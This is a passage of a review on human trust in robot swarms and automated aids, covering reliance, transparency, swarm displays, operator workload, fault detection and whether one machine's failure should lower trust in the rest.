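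Total mistakes can also rise. A sharper participant might doubt 5% of right recommendations but 95% of wrong ones. If they acted on those doubts, they would make five mistakes per 100 decisions with either swarm. If the more reliable swarm's record persuaded them to stop checking, they would accept all ten of its wrong recommendations. A more reliable swarm reduces total mistakes only if it prevents more mistakes than people add by checking less.

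The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. Suppose that collecting the wrong target or leaving the right one because of a bad recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good recommendation. If the participant in the table acted on every doubt about the more reliable swarm, their mistakes would do 38 units of harm (18 + 10 × 2). If they ignored their doubts, they would make half as many mistakes as with the less reliable swarm but do more harm, 100 units instead of 92.

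In the table, a participant who acts on every doubt correctly rejects 32 recommendations from the less reliable swarm but only 8 from the more reliable one, because the more reliable swarm makes fewer errors. Researchers can tell whether people have become less likely to catch an error only by calculating the share of wrong recommendations that people reject. The participant also accepts 56 recommendations from the less reliable swarm and 74 from the more reliable one while treating doubts in the same way, so reliance can rise without any increase in trust.

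Hussein and colleagues' participants may have stopped checking the swarm's answers, or they may have kept checking but given their doubts less weight. If they had stopped, they should have responded faster, and their response times did not change significantly. But an experiment with 32 people could have missed a modest change.

### Trust based on reliability and trust based on transparency

The same researchers published another experiment in the journal Ergonomics in 2020. It also had 32 participants, who worked with a swarm at different levels of reliability and transparency. Transparency is how far an interface shows what the swarm is doing, why, and what it will do next. The researchers wanted to know whether trust based on a swarm's good record affects behaviour differently from trust based on being able to see how the swarm works.

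People with more reliability-based or transparency-based trust relied on the swarm more and responded faster. But those with more reliability-based trust rejected fewer of the swarm's errors, while those with more transparency-based trust rejected more of them. The researchers conclude that transparency is necessary when people take part in a swarm's decisions, especially if the swarm is highly reliable.

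People can rely on a swarm more and also catch more of its errors if they get better at telling when it is right. In the earlier example, the participant who acted on half of their doubts about the more reliable swarm accepted 87 recommendations, 81 right and six wrong. Suppose a clearer display helped that person accept 86 of the 90 right recommendations and reject seven of the ten wrong ones. They would then accept 89 recommendations, and their mistakes (right recommendations rejected plus wrong ones accepted) would fall from 15 to seven.

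This pattern suggests that transparency did more than raise trust, because a general increase in trust should have made people accept more errors. Better-calibrated trust should also produce this pattern in people's decisions. However, the finding is a correlation, so it does not establish that trust caused the extra correct rejections. Transparency may have given people the information they needed to spot errors and, separately, made them like the swarm more.

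An experiment with automated advice that did not come from a swarm supports this second explanation. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, nearly 200 people received advice of high or low reliability, with medium or high transparency. Average trust was 3.14 with the more reliable advice and 2.30 with the less reliable advice, but transparency had no detectable effect on trust. People given high transparency still reached correct decisions in 25% less time and reported a slightly lower workload.

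Hussein and colleagues report that transparency improved reliance and performance in some studies, while in others people worked less efficiently and gained little from it. They suggest the results may depend partly on how designers implemented transparency and partly on how much information each person can handle.

They also point out that most systems designed to adapt to an operator's trust respond only when trust falls. They argue that such systems should also respond to over-trust, for example by revealing more of the automation's weaknesses. To do this well, a system would need to distinguish an operator who has stopped checking from one who is right to accept nearly everything, and both would have a high acceptance rate. Designers could tell the two operators apart by occasionally inserting a recommendation they know to be wrong and seeing whether the operator rejects it.

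## Showing operators the group or its members

To make a swarm transparent, designers can either draw every robot and let the operator work out what the group is doing, or replace the robots with a summary, such as an outline, a count or a coloured map. Drawing every robot lets the operator watch the group's behaviour emerge, but it takes a lot of data and soon fills the screen. A summary is quicker to read, but its designer has to decide in advance which facts about the swarm will matter.

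### Moving dots or one icon per swarm

Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, compared showing operators the group with showing them its individual members. Each of their 56 participants supervised four simulated swarms of 200 drones. The swarms worked like honeybee colonies looking for a nest. Drones flew out from a hub, assessed possible sites and recruited others to the ones they favoured. When 30% of a swarm favoured a site, the swarm committed to it, and at 50% it moved there. Participants tried to get each swarm to the best site in range, twice in a row. They could tell a swarm to investigate a site, abandon it or choose it at once.

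Half the participants saw every drone, coloured by what it was doing. The other half saw one icon per swarm, with a section for each of four states: uncommitted, favouring a site, committed to it and moving. Each section brightened as more drones entered that state. Both groups could open windows with exact figures. During the task, the experimenters asked participants questions such as which swarms were investigating a certain site, or whether support for it would fall.

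| | Every drone shown | One icon per swarm | No operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 65% | 90% | – |
| Best site chosen | 75% | 88% | about 74% |
| Average time per decision (minutes) | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

People who saw every drone made the swarms faster but hardly more accurate than the swarms were on their own. Those who saw icons improved both speed and accuracy but reported higher mental demand.

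The icons may not account for all of the difference. The two groups of participants came from different universities and took part in separate experiments, though they did not differ significantly in spatial reasoning or gaming experience. The paper's example questions all concern swarms and sites rather than single drones, which suits a display that summarises swarms. Sixteen of the 24 questions also relied on figures shown in the windows, and people with icons kept more windows open, so some of their advantage may have come from reading those figures.

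The result may not hold for other tasks either. Roundtree and colleagues cite an earlier test in which people who had to send a swarm to a goal or keep it away from something did worse when shown summaries than when shown individual robots.

### Predicting and steering a swarm from its outline

People are good at spotting a pattern among many moving robots. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, showed 72 people clips of 2,048 simulated robots that were gathering, flocking or dispersing while some of them moved at random. On average, people could still name the behaviour when 85% of the robots moved at random. Several said they unfocused their eyes and watched the whole screen. But when every robot moved at random, people gave the right answer less often than they did for any of the real behaviours, sometimes reporting a pattern that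 wasn't there even though they could see all the robots.

Walker then compared four displays of a 256-robot swarm:

- Every robot, with its position and heading. This takes 768 numbers per update.
- An outline, made up of an ellipse around the swarm, a smaller one around its middle half and a cross at its centre. This takes 34 numbers.
- Up to eight robots from the edge of the swarm, which takes at most 16 numbers.
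- A selection of robots spread throughout the swarm.

In one experiment, 26 people watched a swarm for 30 seconds and drew the area they thought it would cover at the end. Walker scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the real swarm by the total area the two covered. A drawing the same size as the swarm that overlapped half of it would score 33%. In another experiment, 21 people steered a flock past obstacles to a goal. The simulation paused three times in each trial for them to estimate the flock's position and heading.

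| Display | Prediction score | Time to goal | Estimates of position | Estimates of heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot | 50.5% | Joint best | Joint best | Best |
| Outline | 51.2% | Joint best | Joint best | Middle |
| Robots throughout the swarm | 46.9% | Joint best | Joint worst | Middle |
| Robots at the edge | 45.5% | Worst | Joint worst | Worst |

"Joint" means that the displays did not differ significantly, though with so few people the study could have missed a modest difference. Even so, the outline did almost as well as the full display while using less than a twentieth of the data. It was weaker for heading, which people had to infer from the movement of the cross.

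That weakness could affect trust. In the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon experiments, operators' trust was closely linked to how well the robots' headings lined up, and an operator who sees only an outline can't tell whether they do. They might rely more on the swarm's spread, or pay more attention to its results. Walker's experiments on recognition, prediction and steering did not measure trust, so they don't show whether seeing only an outline affects it.

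Across participants, preference did not correlate with performance. People liked the full display best in both experiments. In the steering experiment, they ranked the display of robots spread throughout the swarm last, although they performed worse with the display of robots at the edge.

### When people want a heat map

A heat map colours an area according to how much of the swarm is there or how well the swarm has covered it. In *Designing a user-centered interaction interface for human–swarm teaming* (2021), Soorati, Clark and colleagues asked 100 participants about ways of displaying a swarm and concluded that a heat map was more effective for usability and acceptance.

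The preference depended on the job. According to *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, a later paper from the same group, people preferred heat maps for large swarms, urgent tasks and tracking the swarm's progress. They preferred to see individual drones when looking for errors or working out what had gone wrong. An operator on a real mission needs to do both kinds of work, and may not know to look for errors if the heat map looks normal.

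### What a summary can hide

The ring of five robots described earlier shows how a correct summary can mislead. Averaging with neighbours brought the robots' headings together without changing the overall average, so an arrow showing that average would have pointed to 60 degrees in every round, both when the headings were spread over 150 degrees and when they agreed to within one degree. An operator who saw only the arrow could not have told a scattered swarm from an aligned one. Displaying one more number, the gap between the two most different headings, would solve the problem.

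Summaries can also hide robots that have stopped following the group. In Roundtree and colleagues' experiment, a few drones sometimes got lost when their hub moved. They never received the order to abandon a site and could go on exploring it, so the information window still showed some support for that site. The researchers think this may have led operators to repeat an order they needed to give only once.

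Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the window should show zero support as soon as the operator gives the order, and that the display could remove lost drones after a while. These changes would prevent some pointless commands, but they would also make the swarm look more obedient than it was and remove a sign that some drones were out of contact. A window that read "order sent, four drones not responding" would prevent the same confusion without hiding the fault.

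### How swarm size affects workload

One reason to summarise a swarm is that tracking individual robots is hard work, and their number can change during a mission as some fail and others join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined these changes in two studies with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours flocking across the screen. One drone vanished partway through, and participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

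In the first study, the number of drones either stayed the same from one clip to the next or changed by two. These changes made little difference to accuracy but affected workload ratings. Compared with clips where the number had not changed, people tended to rate clips as equally or more demanding after a decrease, and equally or less demanding after an increase. For example, eight drones could seem harder to watch after a clip with ten than after another clip with eight, and easier after a clip with six.

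Hunt and colleagues conclude that small decreases in the number of drones leave a "workload residue" and that small increases ease people in. They report no significance tests, and a simpler explanation is that people who rate one short clip after another may keep each answer close to the last. Their ratings would then be too high after a harder clip and too low after an easier one. This would produce both effects even if people's actual workload depended only on the number of drones on the screen. A physical measure of workload, such as pupil size, could help to separate the two explanations.

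The second study tested changes of 4 to 16 drones. The effect on workload was still visible with changes of four but disappeared at eight and above. Accuracy now fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues argue that a large change shocks people into a mental reset, and several participants described stress or panic when the number jumped. But the researchers had predicted that larger changes would shift workload further from its usual level. The ratings showed the opposite, so it is odd that the researchers count them as support for the prediction.

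Losing a few robots may not bring an operator's workload all the way down at once. Several participants felt relieved when the number fell, but their ratings suggest that some strain remained. The studies can't show whether a summary of the group would help, because the task required people to watch individual drones. A heat map or outline would probably make the work easier, but it might barely change when one drone out of 20 vanished. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often report such a loss automatically. The operator could then use a summary most of the time and look at individual robots after an alert.

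### What experts think a swarm should explain

A display can also explain why a swarm did something. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm experts what operators would need to know. The experts considered two problems with a swarm of drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. In one, the swarm suddenly stopped on its way to the search area, and in the other, it failed to find all the casualties. They suggested explanations for each problem and wrote questions they would ask to investigate it.

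| Subject | Explanations | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | What share of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately do the robots exchange information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What can the sensors not detect? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why did this group of robots get this task? |
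| Design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

Consensus came first in both columns. The experts wanted to know how many robots had detected a casualty, which features they agreed on and whether a dominant opinion was likely to last. A display that shows only the swarm's final answer would leave this out. "Casualty found" could mean that 19 of 20 robots agreed or that only 11 did, and an operator might want to check the second case more carefully.

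Some questions asked for comparisons, such as why one group of robots was better for a task than another, or what would happen if the groups swapped tasks. To answer these, a system needs to work out what the swarm would have done under a different plan, not just record what it did.

The experts also described three obstacles. Reading an explanation takes time, which an operator may not have in an emergency. Explanations become harder to produce and contain more irrelevant detail as the swarm grows. They can also be wrong when messages from the robots arrive late or not at all. One expert suggested withholding explanations that no longer match the swarm's current state. That would avoid misleading operators, but they should still know that information is missing, since lost contact may be the cause of the problem.

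These answers give designers a starting point, but they don't measure what operators need. Most of the experts were academics, and about a quarter worked in industry. The two failures also shaped their answers. For instance, people are likely to ask about a swarm's route if it stops on its way somewhere, but not if it had no planned route.

*Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, by Clark, Naiseh and colleagues, describes the workshop that produced the hurricane scenario, held with 11 professionals from defence and maritime organisations. The professionals divided the information between two people. An operator would see where the drones were, what they were about to do, and the state of their batteries and connections. An analyst would receive images and the positions of casualties. Both would see how uncertain the swarm was. This gives each person less to follow,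 but the analyst might trust a report without knowing that half the drones had lost contact.

### Whether more information leads to better-calibrated trust

It seems natural that people who know more about a swarm will trust it more appropriately. To test this, an experimenter has to change how good the swarm is as well as what the display shows. The ratings in this example are invented:

| Display | Trust in a good swarm | Trust in a poor swarm |
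|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 5 |
| Detailed display A | 8 | 7 |
| Detailed display B | 8 | 3 |

Display A makes people trust every swarm more, while display B helps them tell a good swarm from a poor one. Both displays would score 8 in an experiment that used only the good swarm, so the results would not show this difference.

None of the display studies in this section made that comparison or measured calibration in any other way. Walker's experiments and the study by Soorati and colleagues measured what people preferred or found usable, and Roundtree and colleagues measured understanding and performance. Only two studies compared people's trust when they had different amounts of information.

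The first was by Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*. Eighteen people worked in pairs, using tablets to make nine real robots move objects to a goal. They could command individual robots directly, so this was closer to an ordinary robot team than to a leaderless swarm. Each pair played four eight-minute games with different information on the screen: none, labels on the robots, panels around the edge, or both. The labels showed each robot's task and direction. The panels showed which robots were active or had errors, which objects were in use and what the other person had just done.

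Participants liked the combination of labels and panels best, but they reported the most trust with the panels alone. The combination came second for trust, and labels alone tied with no information. The statistical test showed only that trust differed somewhere among the four games, so the panels' lead over the combination may be due to chance. Still, trust did not simply rise with the amount of information. The combination also ranked third out of four for how clear the information was and how well people understood what the robots were doing.

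The pairs' scores did not differ significantly between the games. Patel and colleagues think learning may have hidden a difference, since people improved as they played. The robots were the same throughout, so there is no way to tell which level of trust was right.

In the second study, the experiment with 120 participants in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, people decided whether blurry images from a drone swarm showed casualties. One group could also ask for a sharper image, which a drone then had to fetch. That group trusted the swarm more (2.53 against 2.18 on average) but reported a higher workload (4.84 against 4.14).

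The extra trust looked undeserved when judged by the number of casualties identified, but other results make it look more reasonable:

| | Blurry images only | Sharper images on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Classified correctly | 73% | 87% |
| Casualties mistaken for something else | 83 | 49 |

The paper describes the groups' overall performance as similar, but this depends on a score that gives speed twice as much weight as accuracy. Assuming the groups were the same size, the scores are about 0.65 with sharper images and 0.64 without. If accuracy had twice the weight of speed, they would be 0.76 and 0.69. For a rescue team that must not overlook anyone, the group with sharper images did clearly better.

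Good calibration would raise trust and accuracy together, but people may also have trusted the swarm more just because they liked having an extra feature. Participants in this group still dismissed a real casualty 49 times, 31 of them after asking for a sharper image. Those 31 cases may have involved the hardest images. A participant who knew that would have been right to stay cautious after seeing the sharper version, but participants rated their trust only at the end of each scenario, so we can't tell whether anyone did.

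The best evidence that information can improve calibration is still the experiment in the previous section, in which people with more transparency-based trust rejected more of a swarm's errors. Researchers could test this more directly by adapting Roundtree and colleagues' task so that two of the four swarms have drones that often misjudge a site's quality, and participants rate their trust in each swarm separately. The better display would be the one that produced the larger gap in trust between the sound and faulty swarms.

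## Whether the failure of some machines lowers trust in the whole group

When one machine in a group fails, an operator has to decide whether to keep trusting the others. Someone with component-specific trust judges each part of a system by its own record, so they lose trust only in the part that failed. If they have system-wide trust, they judge all the parts together, and one part's failure also lowers their trust in the parts that still work. Researchers call this the pull-down effect.

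Keller and Rice compared trust in a whole system with trust in its individual parts in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults, each with its own automated aid. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and that an unreliable aid lowered people's trust in a reliable one.

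Rice and colleagues report that distrust also spread in later experiments with four and eight gauges, even when only one of the eight aids was unreliable. Doubting the whole system might be more understandable with only two gauges, because one bad aid is then half of the system. False alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did.

When one part of a system fails, people tend to lose the most trust in that part and a smaller amount in the others, as Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) explain in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. Even the smaller loss can be harmful. In the research they review, people who distrusted reliable parts responded more slowly, checked more and performed worse.

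### When people can tell the machines apart

Making the machines easier to tell apart has had mixed results in preventing distrust from spreading. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and co-workers in which people identified targets with the help of four drones. Half the participants had drones that looked similar and half had drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size, but distrust spread in both groups.

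Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, tested the effect of giving people feedback on each machine's performance. Lopez and colleagues report that the feedback stopped people from trusting all the machines equally, but that one unreliable machine still lowered trust in the reliable ones.

Whether distrust spreads from one machine to the rest may depend more on how much experience people have with the machines than on how the machines look. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automated subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. Trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others. These participants worked with the plant over several sessions, whereas people in most later experiments had less than an hour with the system.

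Lopez and colleagues tried giving each component its own voice. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, by hand or by delegating to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked in the first 12 rounds. In the next 48, the living-room automation failed 40% of the time while the other rooms kept working perfectly. The students rated their trust in the automation for each room from 0 to 100, once before the failures began and once at the end.

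| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (failing) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, where the failures occurred, which fits component-specific trust. With one voice, trust changed in every room, which Lopez and colleagues count as system-wide trust. But trust in the three working rooms rose by about 20 points rather than falling. The students may have compared the rooms, so that the living room's failures made the others look better. Lopez and colleagues mention one earlier study that found a similar effect.

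The four voices probably did not improve anyone's judgement. The three working rooms never failed, so a rating of 65 was more accurate than a rating of 42. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the students with one voice may have had better-calibrated trust. The researchers prefer their own explanation because ratings of these rooms changed while the rooms' reliability stayed the same.

The experiment also needed a group of students whose lights all kept working, to show how much trust would have risen with practice alone. If trust would have reached 65 without any failures, the failing assistant must have held it down among the students with four voices. That group would then have shown the pull-down effect, which Lopez and colleagues thought it had avoided.

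The number of voices made no statistically significant difference to how often students used the automation. Once the automation began to fail in the living room, students overall used it less there and more in the other rooms. Average use in the three working rooms rose from 34% to 51% of rounds with one voice and stayed at about 35% with four, but individual students varied a great deal, so this difference could be due to chance.

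Lopez and colleagues suggest that they may have found no pull-down because the task was relaxed. Many earlier experiments put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which may have all but forced them to treat the automation as a unit. The students in this study could take their time and set the lights by hand whenever they liked.

People may also distrust machines they have never seen working. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people online to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mistake. They then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. Another 120 people imagined driving a rental car, in some cases with a low-fuel light that came on when the tank was almost full, and rated their trust in devices such as the brakes and cruise control.

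Rice and colleagues conclude that distrust spread to the unrelated devices in both scenarios. But their main statistical tests combined the failed device with the other four, so a steep fall in trust in the failed device alone could have produced a significant result.

Age, gender, income and education did not predict how much trust people lost in the other devices. The only predictor was how negatively people said they felt when automated devices fail, which accounted for about a fifth of the variation. But that question nearly measures the same reaction, and people answered it after reading the scenario and rating their trust.

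Most of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers, but Lyons and co-workers tested 13 experienced fighter pilots, both active and retired. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment. In a realistic cockpit simulator, each pilot monitored four uncrewed aircraft for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one aircraft to strike a ground target. The pilots flew six scenarios, four of which included an unreliable aircraft.

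The unreliable aircraft increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other aircraft. Giving the aircraft different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no detectable effect on trust. The cockpit was busy, which suggests that people can judge machines separately even when they have little time to spare.

Dolan's article attributes the result to the pilots' experience, but the task may also explain it. Pilots had to check each aircraft for errors and then choose one, which is hard to do without judging each aircraft separately. Testing novices on the same task would help show whether experience made the difference. With 13 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate pull-down effect. Lyons told Dolan that the study found no evidence of the effect, and that other researchers need to repeat it with new people and settings.

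### When the machines are hard to tell apart

The operator of a large swarm usually has to judge the group as a whole. A pilot can remember how each of four aircraft has behaved, but nobody could do this for 256 identical robots.

Hamdan and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Capiola and co-workers, who showed people recordings of simulated swarms searching for targets. The proportion of robots that had failed varied between recordings. People generally intended to rely less on a swarm in a future search when more of its robots had failed. For example, they were more willing to rely on swarms that had lost 5% or 15% of their robots than on those that had lost 20% or 50%.

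Those participants only watched, and the swarm's success did not affect their pay. In the experiment described earlier, Hamdan and colleagues tried to make trust matter more by having people steer the swarm and paying them for each target. Twenty-three people completed six searches each. Between 5% and 50% of the robots failed in each search, and an on-screen panel showed that there had been losses.

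| Robots lost | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness rating (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| Intention to rely (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.39 | 3.13 | 3.37 | 3.05 | 3.22 |
| Average time before steering (seconds) | 33 | 19 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 14 |

All three measures were lower after losses of 50% than after losses of 5%, but the size of the loss had no statistically significant effect on any of them. This is weak evidence that losses don't matter, because the study, which the pandemic cut short, was too small. Hamdan and colleagues calculated that, even under favourable assumptions, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it accounted for at least 5% of the variation. The effects they observed accounted for 3% or 4%.

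Ratings of trustworthiness correlated modestly (0.35) with how much people intended to rely on the swarm, but neither predicted when they would steer it (the correlations were −0.01 and −0.10). How long people waited before steering also varied widely. After losses of 5%, they waited 33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 43 seconds. Some may have waited to give the swarm time to settle, a strategy called neglect benevolence, rather than because they trusted it.

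Letting people steer also made the searches harder to compare. Hamdan and colleagues point out that the same command could affect a swarm differently depending on when it arrived, so two people whose swarms had lost the same number of robots might have watched quite different searches. Robots failed in every search, so the experiment could compare larger losses with smaller ones but not a damaged swarm with an intact one.

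A swarm with fewer working robots may also find fewer targets, so a later online experiment by the same research group controlled statistically for the swarm's performance. People still intended to rely less on swarms that had lost more robots. As losses grew, people also thought the swarm was less cohesive, worse at avoiding obstacles and less efficient at exploring. The researchers see these results as support for system-wide trust.

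These results may not show that failed robots lower trust in the working ones, though, because they concern people's intentions to rely on the whole swarm. Suppose someone's trust is 10 for each working robot and 0 for each failed one. If a fifth of the robots fail, the person's average trust falls to 8, even though they trust the working robots as much as before. A fall to 5 would suggest that they had also begun to doubt the working robots. Researchers would need to ask about the working robots separately to distinguish these two effects.

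Controlling for performance doesn't solve this problem. If two swarms have each found 20 targets but one has lost half its robots, that swarm has fewer robots left to search for the next target. It makes sense to rely on it less, even if its remaining robots are in perfect condition.

### Whether people can detect a fault

Operators can limit their distrust to the faulty robots only if they can find them. In *Detecting Swarm Degradation*, Capiola, Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could tell when some robots in a flock had stopped moving with the rest, and how many had done so. People did poorly at both, as they had in the earlier experiment that this one repeated.

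Walker's participants, by contrast, could name a swarm's behaviour when 85% of its robots were moving at random. The two findings are compatible, because people who easily see a pattern despite stray robots may often fail to notice them.

Capiola and colleagues also used cluster analysis, which sorts items into groups that lie close together, and found that the clusters in a swarm were correlated with its reliability. Display software could use this to warn an operator that a flock was breaking up, though the researchers say the methods need more work before operators can use them in real time.

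People may notice a fault more easily once its effects have built up. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, showed people videos of six simulated drones, one or two of them faulty, doing three tasks in a row. Participants' judgments of whether the faults were affecting the group were 55% correct in the first task, 96% in the second and 89% in the third. The paper's test statistics suggest that only 22 people took part.

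Identifying the faulty drone is harder. In Pang and Liu's *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), 50 people watched six drones, one of which had a weak motor that slowed it and pushed it sideways. In one task, 51% of people identified the part of the group containing the faulty drone, and 11% identified the drone directly. In another, 41% found it by noticing that the drones around it were not moving together properly, and 17% found it from its own motion.

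At least about four in ten people in each task failed to locate the problem. Yet participants rated finding the faulty drone as fairly easy, with average scores of 3.75 and 3.99 on a scale where 5 meant "very easy". An operator could therefore blame the wrong drone with some confidence.

### How one faulty robot can mislead the others

A fault in a swarm is hard to locate partly because healthy robots respond to the faulty one. Suppose the five robots in the ring described earlier have all settled on a heading of 60 degrees when C's steering jams at 90. Its neighbours, B and D, each average two headings of 60 and one of 90, and turn to 70. A and E soon begin to turn too. After 27 rounds, all five are within a degree of 90.

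The other four robots have followed their rule correctly, but the group is 30 degrees off course. It is almost perfectly aligned, so an operator who trusts orderly flocks would see no reason for concern. If C had broken down completely and dropped out, the others would have stayed at 60 degrees.

Millard (2016) likewise says in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that the complete failure of single robots does a swarm little harm, but robots that have partly failed can cause problems that adding more robots won't solve. Larger swarms can be less reliable than smaller ones when robots have partial faults, according to research by Bjerknes and Winfield that Cui (2026) cites in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*.

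Cui's paper addresses how to tell a faulty robot from the healthy neighbours it disrupts. If robots vote on which of their neighbours are behaving abnormally, they may flag a healthy one as faulty. A robot that checks only itself for internal faults may miss harm from outside.

In Cui's method, each simulated robot keeps two stress scores. Its internal stress rises as its own performance declines, and its external stress rises when its neighbours send it stress signals. A faulty robot should therefore have mostly internal stress, while a disrupted neighbour should have mostly external stress. Each robot calculates what share of its total stress is internal, and this share determines how much stress it can have before it goes into quarantine.

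| | Faulty robot | Disrupted neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Internal stress | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| External stress | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Total stress | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Internal share | 90% | 30% |
| Quarantine limit for that share | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Result | Quarantine | Keeps working |

The limits in the table are Cui's, and the stress scores are invented. Both robots have the same total stress, but only the faulty one has to stop. In simulations, the method reduced the harm to healthy robots. The method requires each robot to measure its own performance, which a robot with a faulty sensor might do badly.

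To limit the damage, Pang and Liu have each robot give less weight to neighbours that people distrust when it averages their movements with its own. For example, B in the ring might give full weight to itself and A but only a tenth to C. After one round, B would turn to (60 + 60 + 0.1 × 90) / 2.1 = 61.4 degrees instead of 70.

This would only slow the drift in the ring, because C would keep pulling the others towards 90 and nothing would pull them back. The drift would stop only if the others ignored C completely. Some of Pang and Liu's drones were leaders that had been given the destination, which was an extra safeguard.

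The method reduced the drones' final distance to their target from 20.6 to 2.0 metres in one task and from 9.8 to 3.2 metres in the other. Average trust in the group rose from about 2 to about 4 out of 5. The higher trust was reasonable because the group was flying better. But the method relies on human ratings to set a trust level for each robot, and people often could not identify the faulty drone.

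Repairing a swarm may not fully restore trust in it. In *Trust Repair in Human-Swarm Teams*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) found that after a swarm's faulty behaviour was corrected, people trusted it more than a faulty swarm but less than a normal one.

### When it makes sense to distrust the whole group

Researchers usually treat the pull-down effect as an error of judgment, since the reliable parts in their experiments are unaffected by the faulty one. Outside the laboratory, several machines may share a flaw, in which case one machine's failure is evidence about the others.

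Suppose that an operator has a fleet of identical drones. There is a 10% chance that they share a flaw, such as a software bug, that makes every drone fail on half of its missions. Otherwise, each drone fails on 5% of its missions through bad luck. The numbers are easier to follow with 4,000 fleets of this kind:

| | Fleets with the flaw | Fleets without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fleets | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
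| First drone fails | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| First and second drones both fail | 100 | 9 | 109 |

Before any drone has failed, the chance that a given drone will fail is 380 / 4,000, or 9.5%. After the first drone fails, the chance that the second will fail is 109 / 380, or about 29%. The second drone hasn't changed, but the operator now has good reason to suspect a flaw that would affect it.

If a shared flaw were impossible and every failure were bad luck, the second drone's chance of failing would stay at 5% after the first failure. A third possibility is that flaws occur in individual drones. Suppose each drone has an independent 10% chance of a flaw that makes it fail half the time. One failure then raises the chance that the same drone will fail again, but is no evidence about any other drone.

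| What can cause failures | Chance that the failed drone fails again | Chance that another drone fails |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw shared by the fleet, or bad luck | 29% | 29% |
| Flaws in single drones, or bad luck | 29% | 9.5% |
| Bad luck only | 5% | 5% |

System-wide trust is appropriate when the drones may share a flaw, and component-specific trust when any flaw would be confined to one drone. If failures are just bad luck, the operator has no reason to trust any drone less, including the one that failed.

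When a drone fails, the operator often can't tell whether the flaw is shared or unique to that drone. The operator should then lose the most trust in the drone that failed and some trust in the others. Researchers call this pattern a pull-down effect. To show that people are making a mistake, a study has to find that they distrust the other drones more than the risk of a shared flaw justifies.

Trust should also recover slowly in this example. After the first failure, four other drones would have to succeed in a row before the next drone's chance of failing fell below the original 9.5%. The people in Williams and colleagues' study who were "quick to lose, slow to gain" trust may therefore have been responding sensibly, at least for machines that might share a flaw.

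Whether to ground the fleet depends on how much worse a failed mission is than a cancelled one. If a failed mission means a loss of 10 units and a cancelled one a loss of 2, the expected loss from sending a drone before the first failure is 0.95 units (9.5% of 10), so it is worth sending. After the first failure, the expected loss is about 2.9 units, so it is better to keep even the drones with perfect records on the ground until someone has checked for a shared flaw.

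The same reasoning applies to the people who imagined oxygen masks dropping by mistake. A passenger might take the mistake as a sign that the airline maintains its planes badly, and so trust the landing gear a little less. That would be reasonable, but expecting the landing gear to fail would be an overreaction. By contrast, participants who repeatedly see one gauge fail while another is always right have direct evidence that the second gauge is reliable, and should come to rely on that evidence.

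An operator has stronger reasons to extend distrust from one machine to the whole group when the group is a swarm. The robots often have the same hardware and software, just as copies of one AI model have the same weights, and they may be crossing the same rough ground, so whatever made one fail may affect the others. One robot's partial fault can also disrupt healthy neighbours. Even if an operator knows that only robot C is faulty in the ring of five, they should not trust the heading of the other four.

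Sometimes an operator should stop using machines that they still fully trust. Lopez and colleagues give the example of a processing plant that is safe only when all of its subsystems are working. If one fails, the operator should shut down the others too, however reliable they are. A researcher who recorded only the shutdown could mistake it for system-wide distrust.
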